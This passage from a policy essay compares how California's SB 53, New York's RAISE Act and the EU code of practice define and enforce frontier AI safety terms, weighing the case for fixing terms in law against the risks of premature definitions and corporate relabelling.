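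NIST's work has lasted better as a reference. OpenAI names the NIST framework and an ISO standard among the influences on its compliance document, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. Ziosi and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that crosswalks can help organisations navigate conflicting rules, but that much uncertainty remains without wider harmonisation. A company can use a crosswalk to see that two duties overlap, but the crosswalk can't make compliance with one count as compliance with the other.

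California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's rule too. In effect, the regulator would publish a mapping between the two rules with legal force. Either state can withdraw the designation if the rules stop matching.

### The case for fixing terms in law

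A law that sets a deadline or a fine has to define what triggers it. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for example if a large developer fails to report a critical safety incident. The reporting requirement would be hard to enforce if every company decided for itself what counted as an incident.

The attorney general can also take action if a company breaks its own framework, so even terms that the act leaves undefined, such as a developer's thresholds, carry legal weight. This could also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened. xAI softened the wording of many commitments in August 2025, but that was a month before California enacted SB 53.

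Legal definitions can also make reports easier to compare. For example, the EU code defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, so a signatory can't properly use that label for a contractor that depends on the signatory for income. The code also requires a version number, a date and a list of changes for every revision of a framework, which would help anyone maintaining a crosswalk.

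Wording has already started to converge. New York copied California's definition, and OpenAI's descriptions of cyber and CBRN risks closely follow the EU code. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the code, that any developer can copy.

Similar wording is weaker evidence than similar practice, and there appears to be no study of whether reports have become more comparable since the rules were introduced. Much of the relevant material is confidential. The EU's AI Office receives the full reports, but developers only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

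### The case against

A law can make a definition binding before anyone understands the concept well. Anthropic had to revise its threshold for automated research twice within five months. If a legislature had adopted the first, ambiguous version, every developer would have had to work with it until the law changed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this mistake by letting developers set their own thresholds. The EU code may have come closer to making it by requiring measurable tiers for manipulation, a risk that OpenAI says it is only beginning to learn how to assess.

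The limit of 10²⁶ calculations could also become outdated, because developers keep getting more ability from less computing power. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it doesn't have to do this for "catastrophic risk". New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's act. In both states, the legislature has to make any changes.

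Another objection is that developers can comply by relabelling what they already do, as OpenAI did when it renamed "High" to "Tier 2". This may be proper, since a company whose existing practice meets a new rule has no reason to change it, but the new label is not evidence that the law made anyone safer.

Misleading relabelling would be hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies comply. The group was arguing for stronger federal rules, and it gives too little weight to the law's ban on misleading statements, although that ban helps only if someone can compare a company's statements with what it does.

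Ziosi and colleagues also warn in their 2026 paper that companies may exploit definitions to reduce their legal duties. They base this on research about systems for classifying AI in general, and don't identify a developer that has done it with a safety framework. There has been little time for such a case to emerge. The RAISE Act isn't yet in force, and the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

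Regulators could make relabelling easier to check by requiring each developer to publish a crosswalk between its own terms and the legal ones that gives the type of each match and the reason for it. Neither state law requires this, and the EU code has no provision for it.
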